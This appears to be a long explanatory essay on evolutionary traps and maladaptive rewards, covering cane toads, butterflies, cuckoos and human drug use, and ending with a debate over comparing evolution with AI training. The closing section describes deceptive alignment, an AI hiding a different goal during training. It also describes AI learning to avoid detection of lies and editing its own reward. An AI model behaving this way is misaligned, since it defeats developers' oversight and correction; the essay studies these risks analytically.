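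Phillips and Shine tried to teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey and failed, and repeated small doses of poison didn't make snakes more resistant, so learning and acquired tolerance are unlikely explanations. However, they didn't breed the snakes to test whether avoidance is inherited. If toads kill the snakes most willing to eat them in every generation, the survivors will avoid toads even if their young inherit none of that reluctance. Evolution is still the most plausible explanation, especially since several traits changed in a useful direction, but the evidence is weaker than that from breeding ratios in cockroaches.

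Learning may have helped animals that can survive tasting a cane toad. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that fish from waters with cane toads are better at learning to avoid them.

### Populations that stayed in the trap

The same toads have devastated other predators. In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (2021), Pettit, Crowther and colleagues surveyed two species of large monitor lizard at 45 sites across the toads' range. Populations of the tropical *Varanus panoptes* collapsed when toads arrived and at most sites showed no sign of recovery, even where toads had been present for up to 80 years. The lace monitor, *Varanus varius*, was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had other food.

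The tropical lizards had eighty years to adapt, slightly longer than the snakes in Phillips and Shine's study, so a lack of time doesn't explain the difference. The lizards may have lacked a heritable alternative, or too few may have survived for one to spread.

The butterfly *Anthocharis midea* lays eggs on garlic mustard, a plant that people brought to North America, and sometimes prefers it to native plants. According to *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* (2025), the caterpillars can't survive on garlic mustard and avoid it when they have a choice. The caterpillars therefore have a useful aversion that their mother, who chooses the plant, lacks. She is unlikely to learn from her mistake, because butterflies don't look after their young.

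*Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025) describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral because adults of their own species live there, and would rarely choose it otherwise. Adults are normally a sign of good habitat, but they can remain after the coral has died. Neither study has shown how much these mistakes reduce the populations.

### A useful preference that became fatal

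In Nevada, selection favoured butterflies that preferred to lay their eggs on an introduced plant, and this preference later contributed to the population's extinction. Singer and Parmesan followed Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow for more than 25 years (*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, 2018). The butterflies originally laid most of their eggs on *Collinsia*, a small native plant that often withers before the caterpillars have finished feeding. Cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain, which stays green for longer.

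The caterpillars did better on the plantain from the start. In 1982, the team followed several thousand eggs on the two plants. About 24 per cent of those on plantain survived to the second caterpillar stage, compared with 4 per cent on *Collinsia*. That year, about 7 per cent of females preferred to lay their eggs on plantain. The share rose to about half by 1990, and in 2005 and 2007 every female tested preferred it.

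If a single gene variant had caused the preference, the rise between 1982 and 1990 would correspond to a selection coefficient of about 0.28 against the old behaviour in the one-copy model. Several genes may have been involved, so this estimate is rough.

To test whether the change was genetic, the researchers took butterflies caught in 1983 and 1990 and raised their offspring in the laboratory, feeding them all on *Collinsia*. The offspring of the 1990 butterflies still preferred plantain more strongly than those of the 1983 butterflies. Earlier experiments had found no sign that a female's experience changes which plant she prefers.

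In 2005, new owners stopped grazing cattle on the meadow, and the grass grew tall. By March 2007, it surrounded 96 per cent of the plantains but only about 10 per cent of the *Collinsia*. In later measurements, egg sites on plantains in tall grass were more than 7°C cooler than those on exposed plants. These butterflies need warmth. From 2008, the researchers found no eggs, caterpillars or adults. They didn't test the cause of the extinction directly, but they infer from similar cases in other butterflies that it was cooling.

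The butterflies have one generation a year, so they had about two generations to respond. More importantly, selection had already made the old preference rare or eliminated it. If a few females had still laid eggs on *Collinsia*, they might have saved the population. The new preference had not always been harmful. After a severe frost in 1988, the survivors lived only in a small area without *Collinsia*, and the plantain may have kept the population alive.

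### Why cuckoo hosts keep feeding the wrong chick

Sometimes animals keep making a harmful mistake because the alternative is worse. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick pushes out the host's eggs or young soon after it hatches. The hosts then feed it for weeks. Many hosts can recognise and reject a cuckoo's egg, so it seems odd that they accept a chick that looks nothing like their own.

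In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, Arnon Lotem (1993) explains how learning to recognise chicks can harm the birds that cuckoos parasitise. Birds can learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch includes a cuckoo's egg, the host may learn to accept it along with its own. A cuckoo chick, however, is alone in the nest. If a host learned to recognise its young from a first brood that was parasitised, it would learn only the cuckoo's appearance and then reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

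A simplified calculation shows why such learning doesn't pay. Let p be the chance that a cuckoo takes over any given brood, and F the average number of broods a bird has after its first. Let g be the share of a normal brood that a host regains by abandoning a cuckoo chick and nesting again. A host that accepts every chick raises on average

(1 − p)(1 + F)

broods of its own. A host that learns from its first brood raises

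(1 − p)[1 + F(1 − p + pg)]

The learner's total differs from the accepting host's by

−p(1 − p)F(1 − g)

This is negative whenever g is below 1. With F = 1, g = 0.5 and cuckoos taking over one brood in five, the accepting host raises 1.60 broods and the learner 1.52, or 5 per cent fewer. More frequent cuckoo attacks don't reverse the result, because they give the learner more cuckoo chicks to reject but also make the learner more likely to learn the wrong chick.

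Cuckoos can therefore exploit a rule such as "feed the chick in the nest" for a long time without the rule being less adaptive than this kind of learning. An innate ability to recognise chicks would avoid the risk, as would a rule that didn't depend on the first brood. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young*, found that superb fairy-wrens in Australia often abandon cuckoo chicks. Lotem's argument explains why one obvious defence fails, but it doesn't rule out the evolution of others.

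### Populations that nobody counted

Biologists can test only populations that survive, so it is easier to find cases where selection removed a harmful preference than cases where it failed to. Suppose poisoned glucose bait reaches 100 isolated cockroach populations, and only ten contain the variant that makes glucose taste bitter. The other 90 die out. A biologist who arrives 20 years later finds ten populations, all averse to glucose, and might conclude that cockroaches always evolve an aversion to the bait, when only a tenth of the populations did.

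Comparisons between surviving populations can show that evolution has happened, but they can't show how often populations died out before they could adapt. Researchers discovered glucose aversion because a bait had stopped working, and they would not have noticed a population that the bait had wiped out. Altermatt and Ebert could collect moths only from populations that had survived.

Checkerspots recolonised Schneider's Meadow in 2013 or 2014, probably from a population nearly 38 kilometres away. All nine groups of caterpillars that the researchers found were on *Collinsia*. Someone who had seen the meadow only in 1980 and 2014 might have missed the extinction and thought that the original population had never changed its diet.

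Other biases work in the opposite direction. A beetle on a beer bottle makes a memorable story even if bottles hardly affect the number of beetles. A population that evolved a better response within a few generations may never have looked trapped. *A poison'd chalice tale*, a blog post about the checkerspot research, mentions six populations that changed their diet over 50 years, and the extinction at Schneider's Meadow involved only one of them.

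To estimate how often populations escape, researchers would have to choose the populations before knowing the outcome and include those that later disappear. The survey of monitor lizards comes closer to this than most studies because it covered places that toads had reached at different times and recorded where the lizards were missing.

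## Human drug use and diet

Researchers have bred rats for their response to alcohol. They can't do this with people, but they can use Sweden's national registers, which link parents, children and hospital records, to check whether people with an addiction have fewer children than others do today. It is harder to find out why people came to enjoy drugs, because that depends on which plants their ancestors ate, chewed or smoked, and how often.

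### Poisons that people seek out

Nicotine protects tobacco plants from animals. Tobacco plants genetically altered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf area to animals as ordinary ones did (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008, *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*). Caffeine, cocaine and morphine also come from plants and interfere with nerve signals in the animals that eat them.

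An animal that found a plant's toxins rewarding would eat more of them, and the plant would lose more leaves. Natural selection on animals and plants should therefore have made these toxins unpleasant to animals. Yet 34 per cent of people in a 2004 US survey had used tobacco in the past year. Sullivan and colleagues call this conflict the paradox of drug reward.

### Hijack or regulation

Many neuroscientists explain the paradox by saying that drugs "hijack" the brain. On this account, the dopamine system evolved to make animals pursue food and sex, and drugs happen to stimulate it. People learned only recently to purify, inject and bottle drugs, so selection has had little time to respond, which would make drug use an evolutionary mismatch.

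There is good evidence that drugs act on the same neurons as natural rewards. Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, found that drugs increased activity in these neurons and disrupted their responses to natural rewards. But Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, point out that most laboratory animals choose sweetened water or company over a drug.

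Hagen and colleagues propose that the brain instead evolved to regulate its intake of plant poisons, much as it regulates salt. A small dose can be worth taking if it harms a parasite more than it harms the animal. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, uses its food less efficiently when it eats nicotine, but the nicotine also protects it from a parasitic wasp whose young feed on the caterpillar. On balance, nicotine helps only the caterpillars that have the parasite. Hagen and colleagues suggest that plant drugs similarly helped people to fight intestinal worms. Some farmers still use nicotine, or arecoline from betel nut, to deworm livestock.

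The two accounts lead to different predictions. Hagen and colleagues derived most of the predictions in the middle column, and supporters of the hijack account might not accept all of them.

| | Hijack | Neurotoxin regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors' exposure to drug plants | Rare or weak | Regular |
| Children | Take drugs as readily as adults unless someone stops them | Avoid drugs, which could damage a developing brain |
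| Women | No lower use than men unless society restricts it | Lower use than men during the childbearing years, with a smaller gap later |
| People with worms | No change in drug use | Higher drug use |

### Were drugs new to our ancestors?

Sullivan and colleagues looked for signs of past exposure in the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down poisons, mainly in the liver. Many of these enzymes began to handle plant poisons about 400 million years ago, when plants and animals were spreading on land. In a sample of 93 people, DNA differences that alter the enzymes were about a quarter as common as differences that don't, after allowing for how many of each are possible. This suggests that selection has kept the enzymes working. People in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey often have extra copies of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like chemicals. The opium poppy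 is native to the region around Turkey, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, which contains amphetamine-like chemicals.

This is strong evidence that our ancestors were exposed to plant poisons, but weaker evidence that they took doses large enough to be rewarding. The same enzymes break down many other chemicals, so an ancestor who ate bitter leaves would have needed them too. Sullivan and colleagues reply that wild tobacco generally contains more nicotine than commercial varieties, and that prehistoric people knew how to release a drug from a plant and absorb it through the mouth. They think people could have done this for 100,000 years, but that is a judgement about what was possible.

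Even regular exposure to plant drugs would not necessarily have made people resistant. If finding the drugs rewarding lowered fitness by only 0.1 per cent, selection would take more than 200,000 years to make that trait rare. Liver enzymes that break down the drugs well would reduce the harm further, and so weaken selection against the trait. Such defences, which Sullivan and colleagues cite as evidence against an inherent vulnerability to drugs, could therefore help to explain why the vulnerability lasted.

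They also object that first-time smokers usually feel sick, which would be strange if nicotine falsely signalled food or sex. Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and liking may explain this, because a drug could strengthen the urge to take it again without being pleasant. It is still unclear why the nausea doesn't put more people off.

### Children, coffee and cigarettes

Children almost never use drugs. Hagen and colleagues cite a survey of 85,052 people from several countries, in which users of tobacco, cannabis and cocaine reported almost no use before age ten. Nearly everyone who would ever try these drugs had done so by age 20.

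Children might hide their smoking, so Hagen and colleagues also checked blood tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. A smoker typically has about 100 nanograms per millilitre. Of 5,932 American children aged three to ten, only 33 had more than 10, and the highest value was 32. Heavy exposure to secondhand smoke could account for all 33 results, so the tests give no clear evidence that any of the children smoked, even though 1,111 of them lived with a smoker and could probably have found cigarettes.

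Adults try hard to keep children away from tobacco but are more relaxed about caffeine. American children get about as much caffeine from soft drinks as adults do, but they drink very little coffee. Their coffee consumption rises in adolescence, as smoking does. Hagen and colleagues attribute this pattern to aversion. Children are more sensitive than adults to at least one bitter chemical and are more likely to refuse food that looks unfamiliar.

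This is good evidence that children have strong defences against plant poisons, but it is consistent with both accounts. A child who spits out coffee never absorbs enough caffeine to trigger a dopamine reward. Weaker defences in adolescence would then allow drugs to hijack the dopamine system. The age pattern counts against the claim that anyone who likes sugar will also take drugs, but it doesn't show that drug use ever benefited adults.

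### Women and tobacco

Nicotine can harm a developing foetus. Before modern contraception, women were pregnant or breastfeeding for much of the time between their late teens and late thirties, so selection may have given them a stronger aversion to plant poisons than men. Consistent with this, men use most drugs more than women do in most countries. That pattern fits poorly with the argument that the female reward system is easier to hijack, for which researchers cite evidence that female rats learn to take cocaine faster than males and that women progress faster from first use to dependence.

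In *The low prevalence of female smoking in the developing world*, Hagen, Garfield and Sullivan (2016) tested the idea across 173 countries. About 3 per cent of women smoke in developing countries and 17 per cent in developed ones, while the rate for men is close to 30 per cent in both. After adjustment for income and women's rights, each standard deviation increase in fertility was associated with a 23 to 42 per cent lower smoking rate among women. Where fertility was high, women past menopause also smoked more than younger women, as the regulation account predicts.

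But women also smoked less in countries with more gender inequality, whatever the fertility rate. Men smoked slightly less in countries with high fertility too, which protection of a foetus can't explain. Countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to separate biology from custom.

Evidence from individual populations conflicts. Roulette reports in *Cultural models and gender differences in tobacco use among Congo Basin hunter-gatherers* that Aka women smoke far less than Aka men, although nobody forbids it, and become more likely to smoke as they age. Among the Jenu Kuruba, former hunter-gatherers in southern India, about 77 per cent of women of childbearing age use tobacco, the same rate as men. Placek, Magnan and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of information about tobacco-related reproductive vs. general health risks*, gave 92 women in these communities a talk on either the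 reproductive harms of tobacco or its general harms, such as cancer. The women had known little about the reproductive harms, but hearing about them reduced tobacco use no more than the other talk did.

The sex difference in smoking has also shrunk quickly in many rich countries. *Understanding female smoking in urban China* attributes this partly to marketing that linked cigarettes with women's emancipation. An evolved aversion may still influence women's smoking, but social conditions can evidently override it.

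### Do drugs protect people from worms?

The Aka are a good population in which to test the proposed benefit because they have high rates of worm infection and little access to medicine. In *High prevalence of cannabis use among Aka foragers of the Congo Basin*, Roulette, Kazanji and colleagues found that men with more of a cannabis marker in their bodies had fewer worms and, a year after treatment with a deworming drug, less reinfection. WSU News' *Medical marijuana* reports that Hagen had earlier found fewer worms in the heavier tobacco smokers.

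These are correlations, but the tobacco research also included an experiment. Two weeks after treatment for worms, men had less cotinine in their saliva than men who had received a placebo. The regulation account predicts that people smoke less when they have fewer worms, which would explain this result. But an infection may also change how fast the body processes nicotine, in which case the men may have smoked as much as before. Hagen himself cautions that nobody has directly shown that nicotine kills worms in humans.

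Tobacco comes from the Americas, so the ancestors of the Aka can't have evolved an appetite for it in particular. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that selection favoured a taste for a broader class of chemicals that act on the same nerve receptors. To support that, researchers would have to show that such a taste raised fitness, not only that it reduced worm numbers.

Plant drugs can also have both good and bad effects on health. *An evolutionary perspective on the use of betel nut* compares betel nut users with non-users among 1,264 adults in Bangladesh. Users had lower levels of a marker of inflammation. Male users were more likely to have anaemia and less likely to have diabetes, while female users showed neither difference.

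### Do people with addictions have fewer children?

Drug reward, whatever its origin, is maladaptive today only if people who have it leave fewer descendants than people with an available alternative. Power, Kyaga and colleagues (2013), in *Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa*, used registers covering nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1950 and 1970. About 56,000 of them, or 2.4 per cent, had a diagnosis of alcohol or drug abuse in the hospital records. The table compares how many children they had with the figure for the general population.

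| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People with a substance abuse diagnosis | 22% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Their siblings without the diagnosis | 3% more | 5% more |

Power and colleagues estimate that the siblings' extra children make up for most of the loss, so that these families' genetic contribution falls by about 3 per cent per generation. A single risk variant would decline more slowly, because many people outside these families also carry it.

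By a rough calculation, the selection could be weak. About 70 per cent of the people with a diagnosis were men, so the average loss was about 18 per cent. If addiction caused all of this loss, a variant that prevented all substance abuse and had no other effect would raise the average number of children by only 0.4 per cent. In the one-copy model, the variant would take about 2,200 generations, or 55,000 years, to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. A variant that reduced the risk by a tenth would take ten times as long.

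The true loss could be larger or smaller. If something about these families, such as religion or a habit of marrying young, raises everyone's fertility, siblings are a fairer comparison than the general population. Men with a diagnosis had 24 per cent fewer children than their brothers, and women 12 per cent fewer than their sisters. The loss could also be overstated, because hospital records pick out severe cases and the register may not link fathers with chaotic lives to all their children. Power and colleagues adjusted for the parents' education, and adjusting for other psychiatric disorders made little difference to the substance abuse results.

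Childlessness might also lead to heavy drinking. Kravdal, Flatø and Torvik (2025), in *Fertility among Norwegian Women and Men with Mental Disorders*, point out that lifetime totals like those in the Swedish study leave the direction of cause uncertain. To address this, they related births in Norway to disorders recorded two years earlier and compared siblings. But they left out alcohol use disorder because it was hard to identify in their registers, so the direction of cause remains uncertain for addiction.

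### Genetic risk and family size

Researchers can also look for selection in genetic data. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants on a person's risk of a disorder. *Reproductive fitness and genetic risk of psychiatric disorders in the general population* (Mullins, Ingason and colleagues, 2017) compared these scores with number of children in 93,720 Icelanders aged 45 or over who had none of the diagnoses under study. People whose scores corresponded to twice the risk of autism had 0.25 fewer children on average, while those whose scores corresponded to twice the risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had 0.15 more. Scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder showed no clear association with number of children.

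Mullins and colleagues didn't study addiction, so their results can't substitute for evidence about it. They also excluded people with a diagnosis. This makes sense for finding hidden benefits in healthy carriers, but it leaves out the people who suffer most of the harm, and a selection coefficient has to average over both groups.

The ADHD result does show that a higher genetic risk for a disorder can be associated with having more children. *The genetic relationship between female reproductive traits and six psychiatric disorders* also found that, among 220,685 British women, those with a higher genetic risk of ADHD tended to give birth earlier and have more children. Power and colleagues mention sexual risk-taking as a possible link between substance abuse and fertility. This benefit may depend on modern conditions, though, because contraception and low child mortality have changed which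 behaviours lead to large families.

### Selection on alcohol metabolism

Alcohol has long been part of the diet of fruit-eating animals. According to *The Promise of an Evolutionary Perspective of Alcohol Consumption*, its smell can lead them to ripe fruit and it supplies calories, although too much is toxic. An attraction to alcohol could therefore have been useful well before humans began making it.

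The body breaks alcohol down in two main steps. One enzyme turns it into toxic acetaldehyde, and another turns that into acetate, which is much less harmful. Many East Asians carry a variant of the gene *ADH1B* that speeds up the first step, and many carry a variant of *ALDH2* that slows the second. When acetaldehyde builds up, the drinker flushes and feels sick. People with these variants tend to drink less and are less likely to become dependent on alcohol.

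Geneticists have found signs of recent selection on a variant of *ADH1B* in East Asia, where many carriers share long identical stretches of DNA around it. Such stretches break up over the generations, so the variant probably spread quickly. It is less certain that heavy drinking was the reason, because the enzyme this gene encodes also acts on chemicals other than alcohol.

These variants change what happens after a person drinks alcohol but leave the reward circuit in general unchanged. A carrier may learn to avoid alcohol and still find nicotine or cocaine as rewarding as anyone else. The cockroaches that evolved an aversion to glucose also kept their taste for other sugars, though their mutation changed the taste signal itself. In both cases, selection favoured a narrow change that avoided the side effects of altering every reward at once.

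### Sweet and fatty food

Unlike most drugs, sugar and fat provide calories, which people need. In *Sugar Addiction*, Wiss, Avena and Rada (2018) argue that storing fat helped people through famines, while the effort of finding food kept their weight down. Farming, industrial food production and sedentary habits then removed both the famines and the effort. Wiss and colleagues also note that tasty food releases less dopamine as it becomes familiar, whereas drugs raise dopamine each time.

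Unhealthy diets affect far more people than addiction does, but they may have a smaller effect on how many children each person has, partly because much of the illness comes after the childbearing years. As an invented example, suppose a strong taste for sugar makes 30 per cent of its carriers ill, and those people have 1 per cent fewer children as a result. The selection coefficient would be 0.003, slightly less than the 0.004 calculated for substance abuse, although more than ten times as many people would be ill. A small reproductive benefit during food shortages could cancel this loss.

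### Mutation, balancing selection or neutrality

In 2006, Matthew Keller and Geoffrey Miller compared three explanations for why harmful, heritable mental disorders are common. New mutations may replace harmful variants as fast as selection removes them. Balancing selection may keep variants that help some carriers and harm others. Or the variants may have been neutral in ancestral environments and become harmful only recently. Keller and Miller thought that mutations in many genes best explained severe disorders such as schizophrenia. All three explanations concern differences between people, so they can't explain why nearly everyone's brain responds to drugs.

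Power and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing how many children patients and their siblings had. If new mutations cause a disorder, patients should have far fewer children than normal and their siblings a normal number. Schizophrenia comes close to this pattern, since male patients had 77 per cent fewer children and siblings differed only slightly from normal. If balancing selection maintains the variants behind a disorder, siblings should have more children than normal, as Power and colleagues found for substance abuse. If the variants were neutral and have only recently become harmful, siblings should have slightly fewer.

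The Swedish figures for substance abuse therefore seem to support balancing selection, but the test is weak. Risk variants may not reduce the fertility of a sibling who never drinks heavily. If the family's circumstances also raised fertility by a few per cent, variants that became harmful only recently would produce the same figures. Power and colleagues acknowledge that a shared environment could explain the siblings' extra children.

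Larger genetic studies make it less likely that new mutations are the main explanation for addiction. A 2023 analysis led by Alexander Hatoum combined data from more than a million people and found 19 common variants associated with general addiction risk. Many more probably contribute. New harmful mutations are usually rare, although this kind of study misses most rare variants. In Iceland, Mullins and colleagues found that people with rare, large DNA changes linked to schizophrenia or autism had 0.28 fewer children on average. They concluded that common variants mostly escape selection because each has such a small effect.

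The same is probably true of common variants that affect addiction. A variant that raised carriers' risk of substance abuse from 2.4 to just under 2.5 per cent, a relative increase of 3 per cent, would have a selection coefficient of about 0.00013. Drift would outweigh selection against it in a population with an effective size below about 4,000. Such a variant could persist for a very long time without any benefit, and one extra child in every 8,000 would offset its harm to reproduction.

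## The argument over comparing evolution with AI training

People like sugar, drugs and sex whether or not these bring them more descendants. Some researchers see this as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI). Selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, yet their descendants use contraception. These researchers argue that developers who train an AI for one purpose may likewise get a system that pursues another. Other researchers think evolution and AI training differ too much for us to learn anything about AI from evolution. The two sides disagree partly because they match up the parts of the two processes differently.

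Developers usually train an AI's neural network by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each connection weight would alter that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers often add reinforcement learning, using a reward function they design. Researchers call an AI aligned if its goals match what its developers intended.

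### Two ways to match the parts

In one version of the comparison, natural selection corresponds to training, and human desires correspond to the AI's goals. In the other, selection corresponds to the developer who writes the reward function, and an animal's lifetime learning corresponds to training.

| In evolution | If selection is like training | If selection is like the developer |
|---|---|---|
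| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers choosing a reward function and a learning method |
| Fitness | The score that training improves | What the developers want |
| Genome | The network's weights | The training program |
| Inherited reward function | Part of the AI's learned goals | The written reward function |
| Lifetime learning | What the AI learns after training | Training |
| Adult desires | The AI's goals | The AI's goals |

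*Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that selection shapes a brain's structure, starting connections and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly treats inherited rewards as training instructions that differ between species. For example, young birds that depend on their parents for food may find it rewarding to follow them.

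If selection is like training, contraception shows that training on the right score can still produce the wrong goals. The taste for sugar fits the comparison of selection to a developer, because it shows that a reward function can differ from what its designer wanted. A learner can also come to value something other than its reward. In an example from *Reward Function Design*, people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. Blocking a reward in this way may be wise for a person, but a developer would have reason to worry about an AI that edited its own reward function.

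### Evolution as a warning

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the warning in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He describes rewards that stand in for fitness, such as the taste of fat. He argues that when human ancestors became able to plan, they used this ability to get more of what they already found rewarding.

An engineer might have rebuilt the reward system at that point so that people wanted only descendants. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no young, and it would see no point in sex with contraception. But selection can't redesign a brain all at once, and adding a planner to the existing rewards took far fewer changes. Selection for a single outcome therefore left people with many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

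Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a trained network that itself searches for plans, and call it a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. In symbols, training looks for

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for the behaviour it chooses, O_base for the developers' objective and O_mesa for the objective that guides the network's own search. Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function has the same nested form. The developers' score depends only on behaviour, so two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

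Suppose developers train an AI to leave mazes, and every exit happens to be green. An AI whose goal is to reach exits and one whose goal is to reach green things earn the same score. In a new maze with a grey exit and a green wall, the second AI goes to the wall. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which an AI with a different goal behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal. Evolution has no close equivalent, because an animal can't protect its inherited tastes from selection by pretending to have others.

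Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hanson's summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they claim that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other conditions. Nobody could easily have predicted ice cream or sucralose from the conditions in which human taste evolved. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small mismatch between taste and health became a large one once people could make fast food.

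The evidence from animals supports a modest version of the comparison. Selection often leaves rewards that differ from fitness, and a change in the environment can make them harmful. This evidence doesn't show how large the mismatch will be in an AI. Yudkowsky's explanation also relies on selection's inability to redesign a brain, a limit that applies much less to AI developers.

### Whether selection has a target

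In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala objects that selection never targeted fitness. It favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. The favoured traits also keep changing. For example, dark peppered moths replaced pale ones in sooty English cities, and pale ones returned when the pollution fell.

Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. Those that make a toxin and its antidote kill those that make neither. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither take over. A bacterium that makes both can then start the cycle again.

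In another example, Sotala imagines a breeder who owns 100 moths and likes pale ones. The variant for paleness makes up 60 per cent of the gene copies. The breeder breeds from all 36 moths with two pale copies, 36 of the 48 with one, and 8 of the 16 with none. The pale variant makes up 67.5 per cent of the copies in the chosen moths. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each pale copy in the original 100 moths leaves an average of 45 copies, and each dark one 32.5. These fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder selected for paleness.

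Sotala argues that people mostly still want what selection favoured in their ancestors, such as sex, children and their children's safety. The desire for children always competed with other desires. Foragers had smaller families than farmers, and people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Sotala expects an AI's goals to be more stable than the analogy suggests, because developers can keep the training target constant.

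However, the warning doesn't depend on selection having had a constant target. A general drive such as curiosity or fear of death doesn't specify actions, so it can lead to new behaviour when people learn more. People have feared disease since ancient times, but they only recently learned enough to act on that fear by eradicating smallpox. An AI could likewise keep the drives it acquired in training and act on them in ways its developers never tested. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares adds that a small mismatch tends to grow when an agent pursues its goal to an extreme.

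Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to the point that many people want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online material, they imagine a safe treatment that replaces a child's DNA without changing the child's personality. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that people value families and not DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) answers that selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal gains no fitness from spare copies of its DNA in every cell. That seems right, but few people try to maximise their number of descendants, and most men, for example, never offer to donate sperm.

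### Whether human numbers show success

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a great success by evolution's measure. He takes that measure to be roughly the number of gene copies, and estimates that the human count is more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. In his view, a failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and nobody has found the ruins of such a species. Cannell concedes that this evidence is biased, since humans wouldn't be here if their ancestors had failed in this way.

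A reader replied to Cannell that selection favours variants that become more common than their alternatives, whether or not the population grows. Suppose carriers of a variant have 2 per cent more young than their neighbours but harm everyone around them, so that a population of carriers produces 10 per cent fewer young than one without them. The variant spreads to every animal and may drive the species extinct. A variant with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have made the population larger. The mice that enjoyed digging too much took over their population for the same reason.

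Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups, and that humans aren't a failure on any sensible measure. He is probably right that humans aren't a failure, and their example counts against the idea that a mismatch between desires and fitness must quickly lead to ruin. But it doesn't show that people want what selection favours. A participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* (2023) notes that genes can spread without their carriers wanting them to.

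Human numbers grew when it was hard to have sex without having children. According to another comment on Cannell's essay, world fertility has since fallen to about 2.3 children per woman, not far above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. An AI could similarly serve its developers well without sharing their aims, as long as conditions stayed favourable.

### Inherited rewards and learned values

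Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think AI training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises their theory. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Repeated rewards build what Pope and Turner call shards, learned influences that affect decisions in particular situations. On this account, genes make the smile rewarding, and learning from that reward leads a person to value friendship.

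Turner argues that genes could hardly specify values that depend on learned ideas. Genes can connect a simple detector to the eye, because the nerve cells there grow in predictable places. Attaching a reward to the idea of death or family is much harder, because each brain forms that idea for itself. If Turner is right, selection had no practical way to give people a direct desire for fitness. Its failure to do so is then weak evidence about what AI developers can achieve, because their training adjusts the whole network.

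Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that natural selection never corrects a person who learns the wrong lesson. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in an AI's abilities without a matching improvement in its alignment. Pope also denies that modern people resemble an AI trained in one environment and released into another. He argues that each person is a new learner, so someone who grows up with sweets and contraception is the product of a different training run from their ancestors.

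*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a case we understand can still be evidence about other cases. Otherwise, people would have to discard most arguments from precedent. This defends using evolution as evidence but doesn't show that the evidence is strong.

A better reply is that AI training has similar dangers even if it resembles lifetime learning. *Reward Function Design* accepts that comparison and still expects serious failures. A reward function that penalises lying can usually penalise only the lies that someone detects, so an AI may learn to avoid getting caught. Pope and Turner's theory explains how rewards become values, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will like those values.

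### Breeders, dogs and direct evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares now stress some of the differences themselves. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), they note that a human genome has only about 750 megabytes to specify a whole brain. They suggest that genes for real friendliness were a simpler solution than complete instructions for faking it. Gradient descent, by contrast, can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so an AI could learn to seem friendly without being so.

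This conjecture is plausible, but it weakens their other use of evolution. If evolution and AI training differ so much that we can't draw reassurance about AI from human friendliness, then we can't draw a very precise warning about it from human contraception either.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares AI developers with dog breeders. Both choose which behaviour to reward and the conditions in which it develops. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But dogs are tame under human control, and the essay also describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that replace people with more devoted owners.

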